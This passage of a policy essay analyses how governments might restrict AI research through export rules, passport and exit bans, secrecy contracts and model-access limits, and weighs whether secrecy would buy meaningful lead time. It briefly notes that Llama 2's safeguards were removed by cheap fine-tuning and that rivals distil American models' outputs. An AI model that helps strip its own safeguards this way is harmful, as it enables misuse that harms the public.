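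If a researcher wanted to publish a laboratory's new method for cutting the computing power needed for training by a factor of ten, the government would have to argue that a foreign team would read the paper, obtain enough chips, spend months training a model, and then do something terrible with it. Each step is plausible, but the harm is neither certain nor immediate. Officials would have a better case for blocking a paper with working instructions for disabling a power grid.

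Judge Robert Warren accepted a less immediate harm as grounds for stopping *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979. He conceded that nobody could build a bomb at home from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He gave two main reasons for treating the magazine differently from the newspapers that published the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Those papers were history, while the article explained how a weapon works. Congress had also specifically authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, whereas no statute had supported the government in the earlier case.

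Congress has passed no such law for AI. If it created a category of secret AI knowledge modelled on Restricted Data, the government could use Warren's reasoning in court. But other judges wouldn't have to follow his decision, because he was a trial judge and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. They might also note that AI methods, unlike the design of a hydrogen bomb, have many peaceful uses.

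Compulsory review of every AI paper would be even harder to defend. Since 1965 the Supreme Court has required censors to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if they want to forbid something, and to carry the burden of proof there. Officials could hardly do that for as many papers as AI researchers now write.

The government has more power over unpublished technical knowledge. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from an Air Force drone project. In 2008, a jury convicted him of breaking arms-export law. He received a four-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011. An AI researcher who discusses a controlled method privately with a foreign colleague could therefore face more legal risk than one who posts it publicly.

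Officials can also suppress an invention through patent law, but this would cover few AI methods. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a secrecy order lasts a year and officials can renew it indefinitely. According to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists, a little over 6,000 orders were in force at the end of the 2022 fiscal year, nearly all of them renewals. But an order applies only to someone who has filed a patent application. Academics can publish an algorithm without patenting it, and companies often prefer to keep their training methods as trade secrets, partly because the Supreme Court has made abstract ideas in software hard to patent.

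### Leaving the country

Americans have a constitutional right to travel abroad, but it is weaker than their right to publish. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the artist Rockwell Kent, whom the State Department had refused a passport because of his alleged Communist ties. The Court described travel as part of the liberty that the Constitution protects, but didn't decide how far Congress could restrict travel. It held only that Congress had not given the department power to refuse a passport because of someone's beliefs or associations.

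In 1950, Congress made it a crime for members of registered Communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. The Supreme Court struck down this law in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) because it was far too broad. It applied to all members regardless of what they knew about the organisation's aims, where they were going, or what they planned to do there.

The government won in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and had published some of their names. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation covering activities abroad likely to seriously damage national security. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation by seven votes to two, reasoning that the department had acted against Agee's conduct rather than his opinions. The Court also held that officials didn't have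 to warn him first, because offering him a hearing after the revocation was enough.

These cases suggest that the State Department could revoke an AI researcher's passport within a day if it had evidence that the researcher was about to give a secret training method to a foreign military. A ban on foreign travel for everyone who knows how to train a frontier model would look much more like the law in *Aptheker*, because it would block visits to relatives in Ireland as well as jobs at laboratories in Beijing. The department would also have trouble banning travel to China alone, because since 1978 it has been able to bar the use of American passports for travel to a country only in cases of war, armed hostilities or imminent physical danger to travellers.

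Congress could improve the government's chances in court with a narrower law. It might restrict only people with access to specified secrets, for a year or two, and give them a right to apply for exceptions. Some lower courts have become more willing to accept limits on foreign travel. In 2021, for example, an appeals court upheld a law under which people with large unpaid tax bills can lose their passports.

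Revoking a passport also doesn't always stop someone from travelling. It is generally illegal for a citizen to leave the United States without a valid passport, and an airline will probably turn the traveller away, but American officers don't routinely check people who drive into Mexico. Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA secrets, was already in Hong Kong when the State Department revoked his passport in June 2013, and he was still able to fly to Moscow.

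Foreign researchers are easier to stop from leaving, which matters because American laboratories employ so many of them. The law lets the president set rules for foreigners' departure, and the regulations still resemble those that officials used to hold Qian Xuesen in the 1950s. An officer can stop a foreigner who is likely to disclose defence information, or whose departure would harm American interests in some similar way, though the person can ask for a hearing. A private company's training method may not count as defence information, but a government that called AI a matter of national survival would argue that it does.

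The president can keep foreigners out even more easily. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's ban on entry from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim, and gave the president wide discretion over who may enter. A similar proclamation could exclude foreign AI researchers almost immediately.

### Contracts and security clearances

The government can avoid many of these constitutional problems if researchers agree to the restrictions. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about its work, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. In 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take all his profits from the book because he had broken his agreement.

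A national AI project could ask its staff to sign similar agreements. People with security clearances already have to report private foreign trips and normally need approval first. Someone who ignores a refusal can usually still travel, but may lose the clearance and then the job. Judges rarely interfere, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the executive branch should decide who is fit to hold a clearance. For the few hundred core researchers in Aschenbrenner's project, these rules could have most of the effect of a travel ban and a publication ban without any new law.

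Contracts don't bind people who never signed one, and they are of limited use against a company willing to do without government business. When the administration cut off its own business with Anthropic early in 2026, it also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record the government submitted to justify these actions as "slim". But a divided panel of a different court, the D.C. Circuit, allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, and Anthropic asked it to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

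The law also limits the pressure officials can apply in private. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not threaten companies to suppress someone else's speech. If the White House pressed a laboratory to withdraw its researchers' papers and hinted at another export order, the researchers might have a case, but they would have to find out about the threat and prove it.

### Europe and China

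European Union law also treats technical knowledge as something people can export. A company needs a licence to email listed technology to someone outside the EU. National authorities can also notify an individual exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item with certain military uses, much as Commerce does by letter. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Paris can usually explain a controlled method to a Brazilian employee there without a licence. EU law exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, though Dutch officials interpreted the research exemption narrowly in the bird flu case.

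A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which nearly all EU members have ratified, also gives Europeans an explicit right to leave their own country. The European Court of Human Rights applied it in 2006 to Konstantin Bartik, who had worked for a Russian rocket designer. Russia had refused him a passport for foreign travel because he had known state secrets. The court ruled against Russia, partly because someone in his position could pass on secrets in many ways without going abroad. An AI researcher could make the same argument, since secrets can be shared over a video call.

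Chinese researchers are far less likely to win such a case. A ministry can impose an exit ban under the 2026 regulation, sometimes without telling the person why. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law or regulation as unconstitutional.

### What a president could do in a day

| Measure | How quickly the US could impose it | What courts would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Bar foreign researchers from entering | A day, by proclamation | Allow it |
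| Cut foreigners off from a named model | A day, by letter | Uncertain, because no court has ruled on whether use is an export |
| Revoke one researcher's passport | A day | Allow it with evidence of planned harm |
| Stop one foreign researcher from leaving | A day, under existing rules | Allow it for defence secrets; less certain for company secrets |
| Ban the release of certain open weights | Days or weeks, by a Commerce rule | Perhaps allow a narrow ban |
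| Restrict travel and publication by project staff | Weeks, through contracts and clearances | Allow it |
| Make some AI knowledge secret, whoever discovers it | Only with an act of Congress | Uncertain, and harder to defend the more it covers |
| Require review of all AI papers | Only with an act of Congress | Stop it |
| Forbid all American AI researchers to travel abroad | Only with an act of Congress | Stop it |

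A president could also announce one of the last three measures without Congress and wait for someone to sue. A judge can suspend such a measure within days, but judges tend to defer to the government when it warns of a catastrophe they can't assess, as Warren did in 1979. His order lasted more than six months, and a laboratory with a new training method could gain a substantial lead in that time.

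## Would restrictions contain the technology, and what would they cost?

Restrictions on people and papers would probably keep a new AI method from a determined rival for months, not years. A government could make good use of those months. But the restrictions would slow its own laboratories, drive away foreign researchers and make it harder for outsiders to find safety problems.

### A worked example

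Suppose an American laboratory finds a better way to train AI models. A rival gets the method when it leaks, after L months, or when the rival's own researchers rediscover it, after R months, whichever comes first. Travel bans and secrecy rules can postpone a leak but not rediscovery, so they raise only L.

Suppose a rival would take 8 months to rediscover a method, but a leak gives it the method after 3. A crackdown that postpones the leak by 15 months, to month 18, delays the rival's access by only 5 months, because the rival still rediscovers the method after 8. If the restrictions also slow the home laboratory by a fifth, it loses 1.6 months of progress over those 8 months, which leaves a net gain of 3.4 months.

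| Case | Leak postponed from month 3 to | Rediscovery | Delay gained | Progress lost at home | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | Month 18 | Month 8 | 5 months | 1.6 months | 3.4 months |
| Quick rediscovery | Month 18 | Month 4 | 1 month | 0.8 months | 0.2 months |
| Slow rediscovery | Month 18 | Month 24 | 15 months | 3.6 months | 11.4 months |
| Leaky restrictions | Month 6 | Month 8 | 3 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |

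The home laboratory loses more time the longer the restrictions last. In the basic example, a government that kept them in place for 25 months would lose 5 months of progress, enough to cancel the whole gain.

Even 3.4 months may be an overestimate, because the subtraction treats a delay in getting one method as a delay to the rival's whole programme. A rival that can improve its models in other ways in the meantime loses less than 5 months, whereas the slowdown at home affects all the laboratory's work.

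### How far behind are the followers?

Nobody can observe L and R directly, but several groups measure how long other developers take to match the best models. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

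Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 trails the American frontier depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department institute that tests AI models, put the gap at about eight months, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a well-known public set of programming problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private result is probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

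The gap may have narrowed since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December. After the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, and added that the months are "denser now" because each contains more progress. Epoch AI has evidence that progress has sped up, since the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

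The estimates are similar for hacking, the ability that worried officials in June 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months and a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. A government that keeps foreigners away from a dangerous model may therefore have about half a year before they can download something comparable, and perhaps a year before they can run it at home.

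These lags give a rough idea of how long methods stay exclusive. When a Chinese laboratory matches an American model seven months after its release, its researchers must have obtained the important methods or found substitutes. The American laboratory may have had those methods for months before the release, so the period of exclusivity is somewhat longer than the lag. On this evidence, 8 months is a plausible value for R, but the lags don't show how much of the catching up came from leaks, copying or independent discovery.

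### Rediscovery, copying and theft

OpenAI's o1 is the best recent case for estimating how long rediscovery takes. OpenAI announced the model in September 2024 but kept secret how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published a paper explaining its training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had worked on the method before announcing it, so the full time to rediscovery was longer than four months. But the announcement showed competitors that the approach worked.

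Some secrets last longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out what is now called RSA encryption, which the agency kept secret. Three researchers at MIT invented it independently in 1977. Very few people worked on cryptography then, while thousands now work on AI.

The number of competing teams matters because a secret lasts only until the first team finds it. Suppose each of six independent teams would take 48 months on average to find a method and is equally likely to succeed in any month. The first will succeed after 8 months on average, and with twelve teams the average falls to 4. Real teams are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they read the same papers and try similar ideas. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers. Many of them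 publish their work, so one team's discovery soon reaches the others.

Nobody knows how often laboratories rediscover one another's secrets, because outsiders can't count the methods that stay hidden. The public cases are the ones where secrecy failed, so the true average for R could be much longer than the o1 case suggests.

There is good evidence that rivals also catch up through distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American companies have had some success in stopping this. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says better safeguards against distillation were one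 reason the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model. The American companies built those safeguards into their services without restricting anyone's travel or publications.

There is less public evidence about stolen weights. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Theft of technical documents is better established. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While secretly working on a startup in China, Ding had uploaded more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and software to a personal account, which an exit ban would not have prevented.

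### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

A rival that has the method still needs chips to use it, and the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres could leave Chinese companies with fewer. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company normally leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If they are right, the rule could delay each Moonshot model by at least six months, which is longer than the 5 months gained through secrecy in the basic example.

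Computing power doesn't explain everything, though. Moonshot has far fewer chips than OpenAI, but it caught up with GPT-5 in under six months. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power to train its model, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot may also have saved some computing by learning from American models' answers.

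Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to look for efficient methods. Z.AI claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), match models three or four times its size. If the United States restricts chips and also hides its best ways to save computing power, it hides the kind of method that Chinese researchers are already trying hardest to find. Chip controls may therefore shorten R.

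A rival with spare chips could make up for a short delay by using more of them. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's treaty drafters cite, the rival would need about 37% more computing power to offset 3.4 months of ordinary progress. To match a method that is ten times as efficient, it would need ten times as many chips until it found the method. Secrecy is therefore far more valuable for a rare large discovery than for the steady stream of small ones, but officials would have to recognise the discovery before anyone published it.

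### What closed borders would cost at home

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the backgrounds of researchers who had papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Among the leading researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In June 2025 Meta named 11 recruits to its new superintelligence team, all of them immigrants and seven from China. The leading laboratories don't publish their employees' nationalities, so these figures describe researchers in general and one company's new team.

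A rule that excluded only Chinese researchers could therefore remove a large part of the staff at some laboratories. Research wouldn't necessarily slow in proportion, because each remaining researcher would have more computing power, but a slowdown of a fifth doesn't look extreme. The dismissed researchers would take their knowledge with them, so unless the government also stopped them from leaving the country, the rule could make that knowledge leak sooner. The United States had a similar problem when it revoked Qian Xuesen's clearance.

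Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 still worked at one. China also depends less on returnees than it used to. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. American visa limits would do little to keep knowledge from those people, and an American exit ban would mostly hold researchers who planned to stay anyway.

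Secrecy makes it harder to recruit even citizens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that researchers, especially the most capable young ones, like to publish because it builds their reputations, and that sharing ideas saves laboratories from duplicating one another's work. But he also points out that companies may invest more in research if they can keep the results to themselves.

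Customers would lose too, as they did when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026. Switching to a Chinese model might not cost them much. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than a small OpenAI model of similar ability on five of seven tests, in one case by 53%.

The people who defend computer systems would have more to lose. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security hole before users receive the update, and an attacker who studies the fix can work out where the hole was. In October, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders who can use a better model have about half a year to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download a similar one. If the United States barred all foreigners from the better model, programmers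 in Britain or Canada who maintain widely used software would lose that head start. A ban would also keep the model from foreign criminals for a while, so a government would do better to give vetted defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, than to exclude people by nationality.

Much safety testing also crosses borders. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and a strict ban on foreign access would exclude its staff. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found the Chinese model's hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models. CAISI, the American institute, downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran both models on its own servers. If China stopped releasing weights, American officials would find it much harder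 to learn how far behind China was, and might overestimate how much time they had.

### If AI does more of the research

AI systems that do AI research would reduce some of these losses, as they do for the fictional company in *AI 2027*. A laboratory would still depend on experienced people to choose research directions and catch mistakes. A government might be tempted to close the border sooner because the loss would look small.

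But AI could speed up rediscovery as well. Suppose the restrictions now slow the home laboratory by only 5%, while AI researchers double the pace on both sides and the rival finds the method after 4 months instead of 8. The crackdown gains the home laboratory 1 month and loses it 0.2, a net gain of 0.8 months. Because research now moves twice as fast, that is worth 1.6 months at the old pace, less than half the 3.4 in the basic example, even though the restrictions slow the home laboratory less.

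The result reverses if only the home laboratory has good AI researchers. Rediscovery then still takes 8 months, and the net gain is 4.6 months, equal to 9.2 months of progress at the old pace. The result therefore depends largely on how long a country can keep its best models to itself. With followers four to eight months behind, the advantage would be brief unless AI research accelerated greatly in that time.

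Restrictions on access could do more harm once a laboratory does most of its research through its best model. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Engineers who may not use that model would be able to do much less, so restricting access to it would amount to dismissing foreign staff.

### Would secrecy make AI safer?

The strongest safety argument for restrictions is that a developer with a long lead can pause to make its system safe. Bostrom imagines that the controls on an advanced AI system need another six months of work after the rest of the system is ready. A developer far ahead of its competitors has time to do that work. If several are close behind, one that skips the work may overtake it, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it. The same problem arises if a safe system is much slower than an unsafe one. Open science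 and code make the race closer, because developers who share the same algorithms differ mainly in their data and computing power.

On the average figures, if the leading American laboratory were seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, it could spend six months on safety and stay barely ahead. With a four-month lead it could not, but adding the 3.4 months from the basic example would extend the lead to 7.4 months and make the six-month pause possible. However, the laboratory's closest competitors are other American laboratories, which a closed border doesn't slow down. The government would have to make all of them wait, and it would have no reason to do so if it only wanted to keep a national lead.

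Chinese developers might slow down too if American ones paused. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, LessWrong, 2026) separates what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own talent, data and chips from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. A laboratory that learns mainly from American models has less to copy when those models stop improving. The current gap may understate how long American companies could pause before Chinese developers caught up, especially if the American companies block distillation first.

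Restrictions could also keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that safeguards would not survive an open release, because the training that installs them can also remove them. Someone did this to Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. The essay also answers the objection that open AGI would help defenders as much as attackers. The United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and nuclear physicists, so they would gain little from a model that gave everyone such expertise, while a terrorist group would gain a lot. This argument is convincing for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill millions, but weaker for software, where many defenders are volunteers who can't hire experts. The essay also argues against building AGI before anyone can control it, an objection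 that would apply to a national project that raced ahead in secret.

Bostrom sees several safety benefits in openness. People who build a system can fool themselves more easily about its safety than about its abilities, because they get quick feedback on whether it works but little on whether it could cause a disaster. Outside researchers can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, because they don't profit from faster progress. A closed project loses their help and would need to replace it with internal critics, for example by setting up a dissent channel.

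Secrecy can also make a race worse by hiding who is ahead. Allied scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, and learned only in late 1944 that the German project was nowhere near one. Two governments that hide their AI projects could each assume, rightly or wrongly, that the other is ahead and cut back on testing. But openness about abilities can alarm a rival as well as reassure it. Bostrom considers the effect of such openness mixed. He argues that it helps society prepare, but that it may intensify the race and shows a government when to take over a private laboratory.

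Secrecy also makes it more likely that a small group will control the only advanced AI, which it could use against everyone else. Bostrom accepts that openness reduces this risk but doubts that it always favours the public. If everyone has the algorithms, power goes to whoever owns the most computers, usually governments and rich companies. But if computers are plentiful and one last idea is missing, a small and unrepresentative group could find it. He also worries that a world with many independent AI powers might be unable to agree on rules for dangerous technologies.

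Goertzel, who coined the phrase "AGI Sputnik moment", argues for open development in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. He thinks espionage will erode any lead built on secrecy, and that advanced abilities will reach everyone within months whoever is ahead. In his view, a closed project would therefore concentrate power and avoid scrutiny without containing the technology. He partly agrees with AI Frontiers, because he doesn't want developers simply to release weights that anyone could copy and strip of safeguards. He proposes a network of AI systems, spread over many owners' computers, whose reasoning outsiders could inspect. A thief could copy the code but not the shared knowledge and cooperation that make the network powerful. He expects the network to stay ahead of such copies because it would improve as more people joined.

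This is an ambitious claim for a design that Goertzel is still building and has an interest in promoting. He acknowledges that an attacker wouldn't need to match the whole network, since a much weaker system might be enough to design a deadly virus, and no one can patch a virus after its release. He also acknowledges that a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and that rich participants could take control of its governance. He replies that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent an engineered virus either, except under extreme conditions such as global surveillance. The measured lags support his view of how fast abilities spread, but a few months of warning could still help people prepare vaccines or repair software.

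Goertzel also expects that his kind of AGI could run on ordinary computers. If he is right, limits on chips would no longer work, so governments would have more reason to control ideas, but they would also have less chance of succeeding.

A government could restrict some kinds of AI knowledge and leave others open. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favours openness about a project's goals and governance. A rule based on this division could keep new training methods secret but let researchers publish ways to test models and reports of dangerous behaviour. Some papers would fit both categories. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to allow its publication.

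## What would make a crackdown more or less likely?

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt made the fullest case that governments won't restrict AGI research. They expected no ban either before or after an AGI Sputnik moment. A ban before it would require officials to hold back products that people already use and like. Goertzel and Pitt couldn't imagine the US government forcing Google back to the standard of AltaVista, a 1990s search engine, or stopping a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved formula with better machine learning code. After a Sputnik moment, they argued, the value of AGI would be too obvious for a ban to last.

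Their main reason is that some countries would carry on and those that held back would fall behind. Nothing since 2012 has weakened this claim much, though it isn't true of every technology. When a field depends on a few centres of money, equipment and experience, a ban in the leading country can slow it everywhere, because the work doesn't simply move abroad. AI was more concentrated in 2012, but China has since built a second centre, so an American ban would now slow the field much less.

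Goertzel and Pitt also argue that treaties take too long, because states struggle to agree even about nuclear weapons and pollution, and AI would keep advancing while they negotiated. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this, since it opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. Governments moved faster on the hole in the ozone layer, agreeing in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible, two years after scientists reported it. But even two years is a long time in AI. A state that acts alone doesn't need a treaty and can move much faster, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order that took effect within hours.

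They thought a country could easily hide a violation, because AI research produces no signal like the tremor from a nuclear test. That was reasonable in 2012, when researchers used two consumer graphics cards to train a network that transformed image recognition. Frontier models now need buildings full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find, at least until training needs far fewer chips.

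Another difficulty was distinguishing work that leads to AGI, which governments would want to ban, from "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task and which they would want to keep. Goertzel and Pitt report that a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests for this and reached no definite conclusion. Officials have since avoided the problem by using other criteria. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the June order named two models. A government can restrict a product without deciding whether it is AGI, but restricting research is harder, because a better way to train a translation program may also be a step towards AGI.

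The claim that AI is too valuable and too widespread to ban is stronger today than in 2012, when Goertzel and Pitt cited trading systems and military planning software as examples. But a government can restrict only new products and leave existing ones alone. That would probably draw few complaints from customers, who protest loudly when they lose a tool they already use, as Anthropic's customers did.

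Finally, Goertzel and Pitt found hardly any advanced economy that had held back a vaguely defined technology, with obvious benefits and uses in many industries, because of speculative long-term risks. They set nuclear power aside because its benefits were modest, its definition was clear, and people saw its dangers as immediate. One reader replied online that the restrictions on cryptography were the nearest example in computing. The American government held back civilian encryption for decades, even though it was useful to many industries. But encryption is easy to define, and the government feared an immediate loss of intelligence gathering rather than a distant catastrophe. It also kept using strong encryption itself. The encryption restrictions therefore don't refute Goertzel and Pitt, who were writing about attempts to stop a technology, but they are a good precedent for a government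 that wants to keep a technology from others.

Goertzel and Pitt hardly consider that second aim. If a rival will continue regardless, a government has little reason to stop its own laboratories but good reason to guard their methods, watch their staff and keep foreigners away from their models. *Soft nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might take control of AI companies, starts from the same rivalry but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Goertzel and Pitt's. It argues that the United States wants to stay ahead of China in military and technological power, and that private laboratories will build the most important systems, so the government will increasingly influence them.

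Goertzel and Pitt allow one exception. If the Sputnik moment proved largely illusory and progress stalled, diplomats might have time to negotiate a treaty to halt development, but progress would then be too slow for a halt to be needed.

### When a shock brings money and when it brings secrecy

Sputnik, the source of Goertzel and Pitt's metaphor, led to few restrictions. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and the first American attempt to match it exploded on the launch pad that December. The American government responded mainly by spending and reorganising. It created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958 and opened NASA that October. In between, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The National Science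 Foundation's budget rose from about $40 million to $134 million in one year.

The United States even relaxed some of its secrecy. In July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the government share nuclear weapons information with Britain, which the 1946 law had prevented. The education act did contain one coercive measure, which required students who wanted a loan to sign a statement that they didn't support subversive organisations. Congress removed this requirement in 1962 after universities protested.

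After Hiroshima in 1945, the United States made a whole field of physics secret. It responded differently to Sputnik in 1957, largely because a rival had made the breakthrough. In 1945 the United States had something that every rival wanted, so it had a lot to hide. Secrecy couldn't take the satellite away from the Soviet Union, and the obvious remedy was to train more engineers and build better rockets. Where the military use was plain, the government combined spending with secrecy. In early 1958 President Eisenhower approved a programme of spy satellites, which officials disguised as scientific research.

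Recent AI policy fits this pattern fairly well. DeepSeek's R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, and some of them called it a Sputnik moment. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* that the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, stressed how badly the United States needed open-source models to catch up. The government's first drastic restriction on a model came when an American company released one with dangerous hacking abilities. China began advising AI executives against travel to the United States soon after its own success with R1. Senator Hawley's bill is a counterexample, since he proposed severe restrictions in response to a rival's success, but Congress hasn't passed it.

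If this pattern holds, the US government would probably respond to an American breakthrough with more secrecy. A Chinese breakthrough would probably lead it to spend more and tighten chip controls, and it would face pressure to let companies build faster. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to protect a breakthrough at home and to catch up with one in the United States. They might take more researchers' passports in the first case and recruit Chinese researchers back from abroad in the second.

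### A breakthrough or a disaster

Gradual progress in AI can lead to restrictions even without a sudden breakthrough. China tightened its travel rules in steps over a year and a half, during which several better models appeared. Gradual progress gives officials time to write rules, but it also lets the public get used to each advance, which reduces the pressure on politicians to act drastically. Measures that officials can adopt on their own authority could therefore accumulate without a major shock. A law that made AI methods secret would probably require such a shock, because Congress would have to agree on it quickly and over the objections of a rich industry.

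The kind of ability the public sees also matters. A model that passes every university exam may impress people without alarming the defence ministry. If a model can break into computer systems, officials already recognise the type of threat, and they have agencies to respond to it and laws written for weapons and spies. That is roughly what happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Lambert believes the flaw in Fable raised a legitimate concern but shouldn't have led to the order.

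An AI accident might move governments further than an AI achievement would. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, published in June 2022 by the pseudonymous writer lc (2022), argues that an AI disaster would have a culprit, whereas most people regard a pandemic as a natural event. lc was replying to people who thought a catastrophe would change little because Covid-19 had killed millions without prompting serious preparation for the next pandemic. lc preferred a comparison with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. No deaths were conclusively linked to it, but lc wrote that it let activists win rules so costly that new American reactors stopped making economic sense. If a technology company's AI killed millions, lc expected a reaction like the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, including new agencies, larger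 intelligence budgets and a war in the wrong country. lc also expected the public to blame the companies and politicians to severely restrict their ability to do or publish research.

The nuclear comparison has two weaknesses. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Regulators also concentrated on power stations and did little to restrict nuclear physicists. Governments might respond to an AI disaster in the same way, by licensing and inspecting companies instead of banning researchers from travelling.

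lc's readers raised other problems. Rob Bensinger thought the title far too confident, and considered it entirely plausible that a disaster would speed AI up overall. Donald Hobson doubted that people would agree on the cause. He imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that had hacked the controls and others blaming human hackers, terrorists or poor security. A year later there might be a fairly convincing case against an AI, but the story would no longer be news, and nobody would know which AI had done it. Another reader noted that the military side of nuclear technology had largely escaped the public's anger, and suggested that governments might stop ordinary people from buying powerful chips while the laboratories continued. That would be a crackdown in some sense, but not on the people most likely to build AGI.

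lc and a reader called TekhneMakre also disagreed about whether restrictions in one country would simply move the work elsewhere. lc thought they wouldn't, because other countries couldn't easily replace the money and networks around American and British laboratories. TekhneMakre answered that AI is much harder to control than nuclear or biological research, because anyone can order chips by post, learn the subject alone and share code instantly. A banned laboratory could also describe its work as something else. Both wrote in 2022, and China's laboratories have since come within months of the American ones, which supports TekhneMakre's argument.

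A more recent precedent is closer to this scenario. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Within weeks, Congress barred citizens of countries that the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism from handling dangerous germs and toxins in American laboratories, unless they were permanent residents. The following year it required laboratories to register these materials and the government to check the people who worked with them. The FBI later concluded that an American scientist at an Army laboratory had sent the letters. Out of fear, Congress had restricted foreign researchers before anyone knew who was responsible, but it had not banned biologists from publishing.

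### Who holds the technology and what they want

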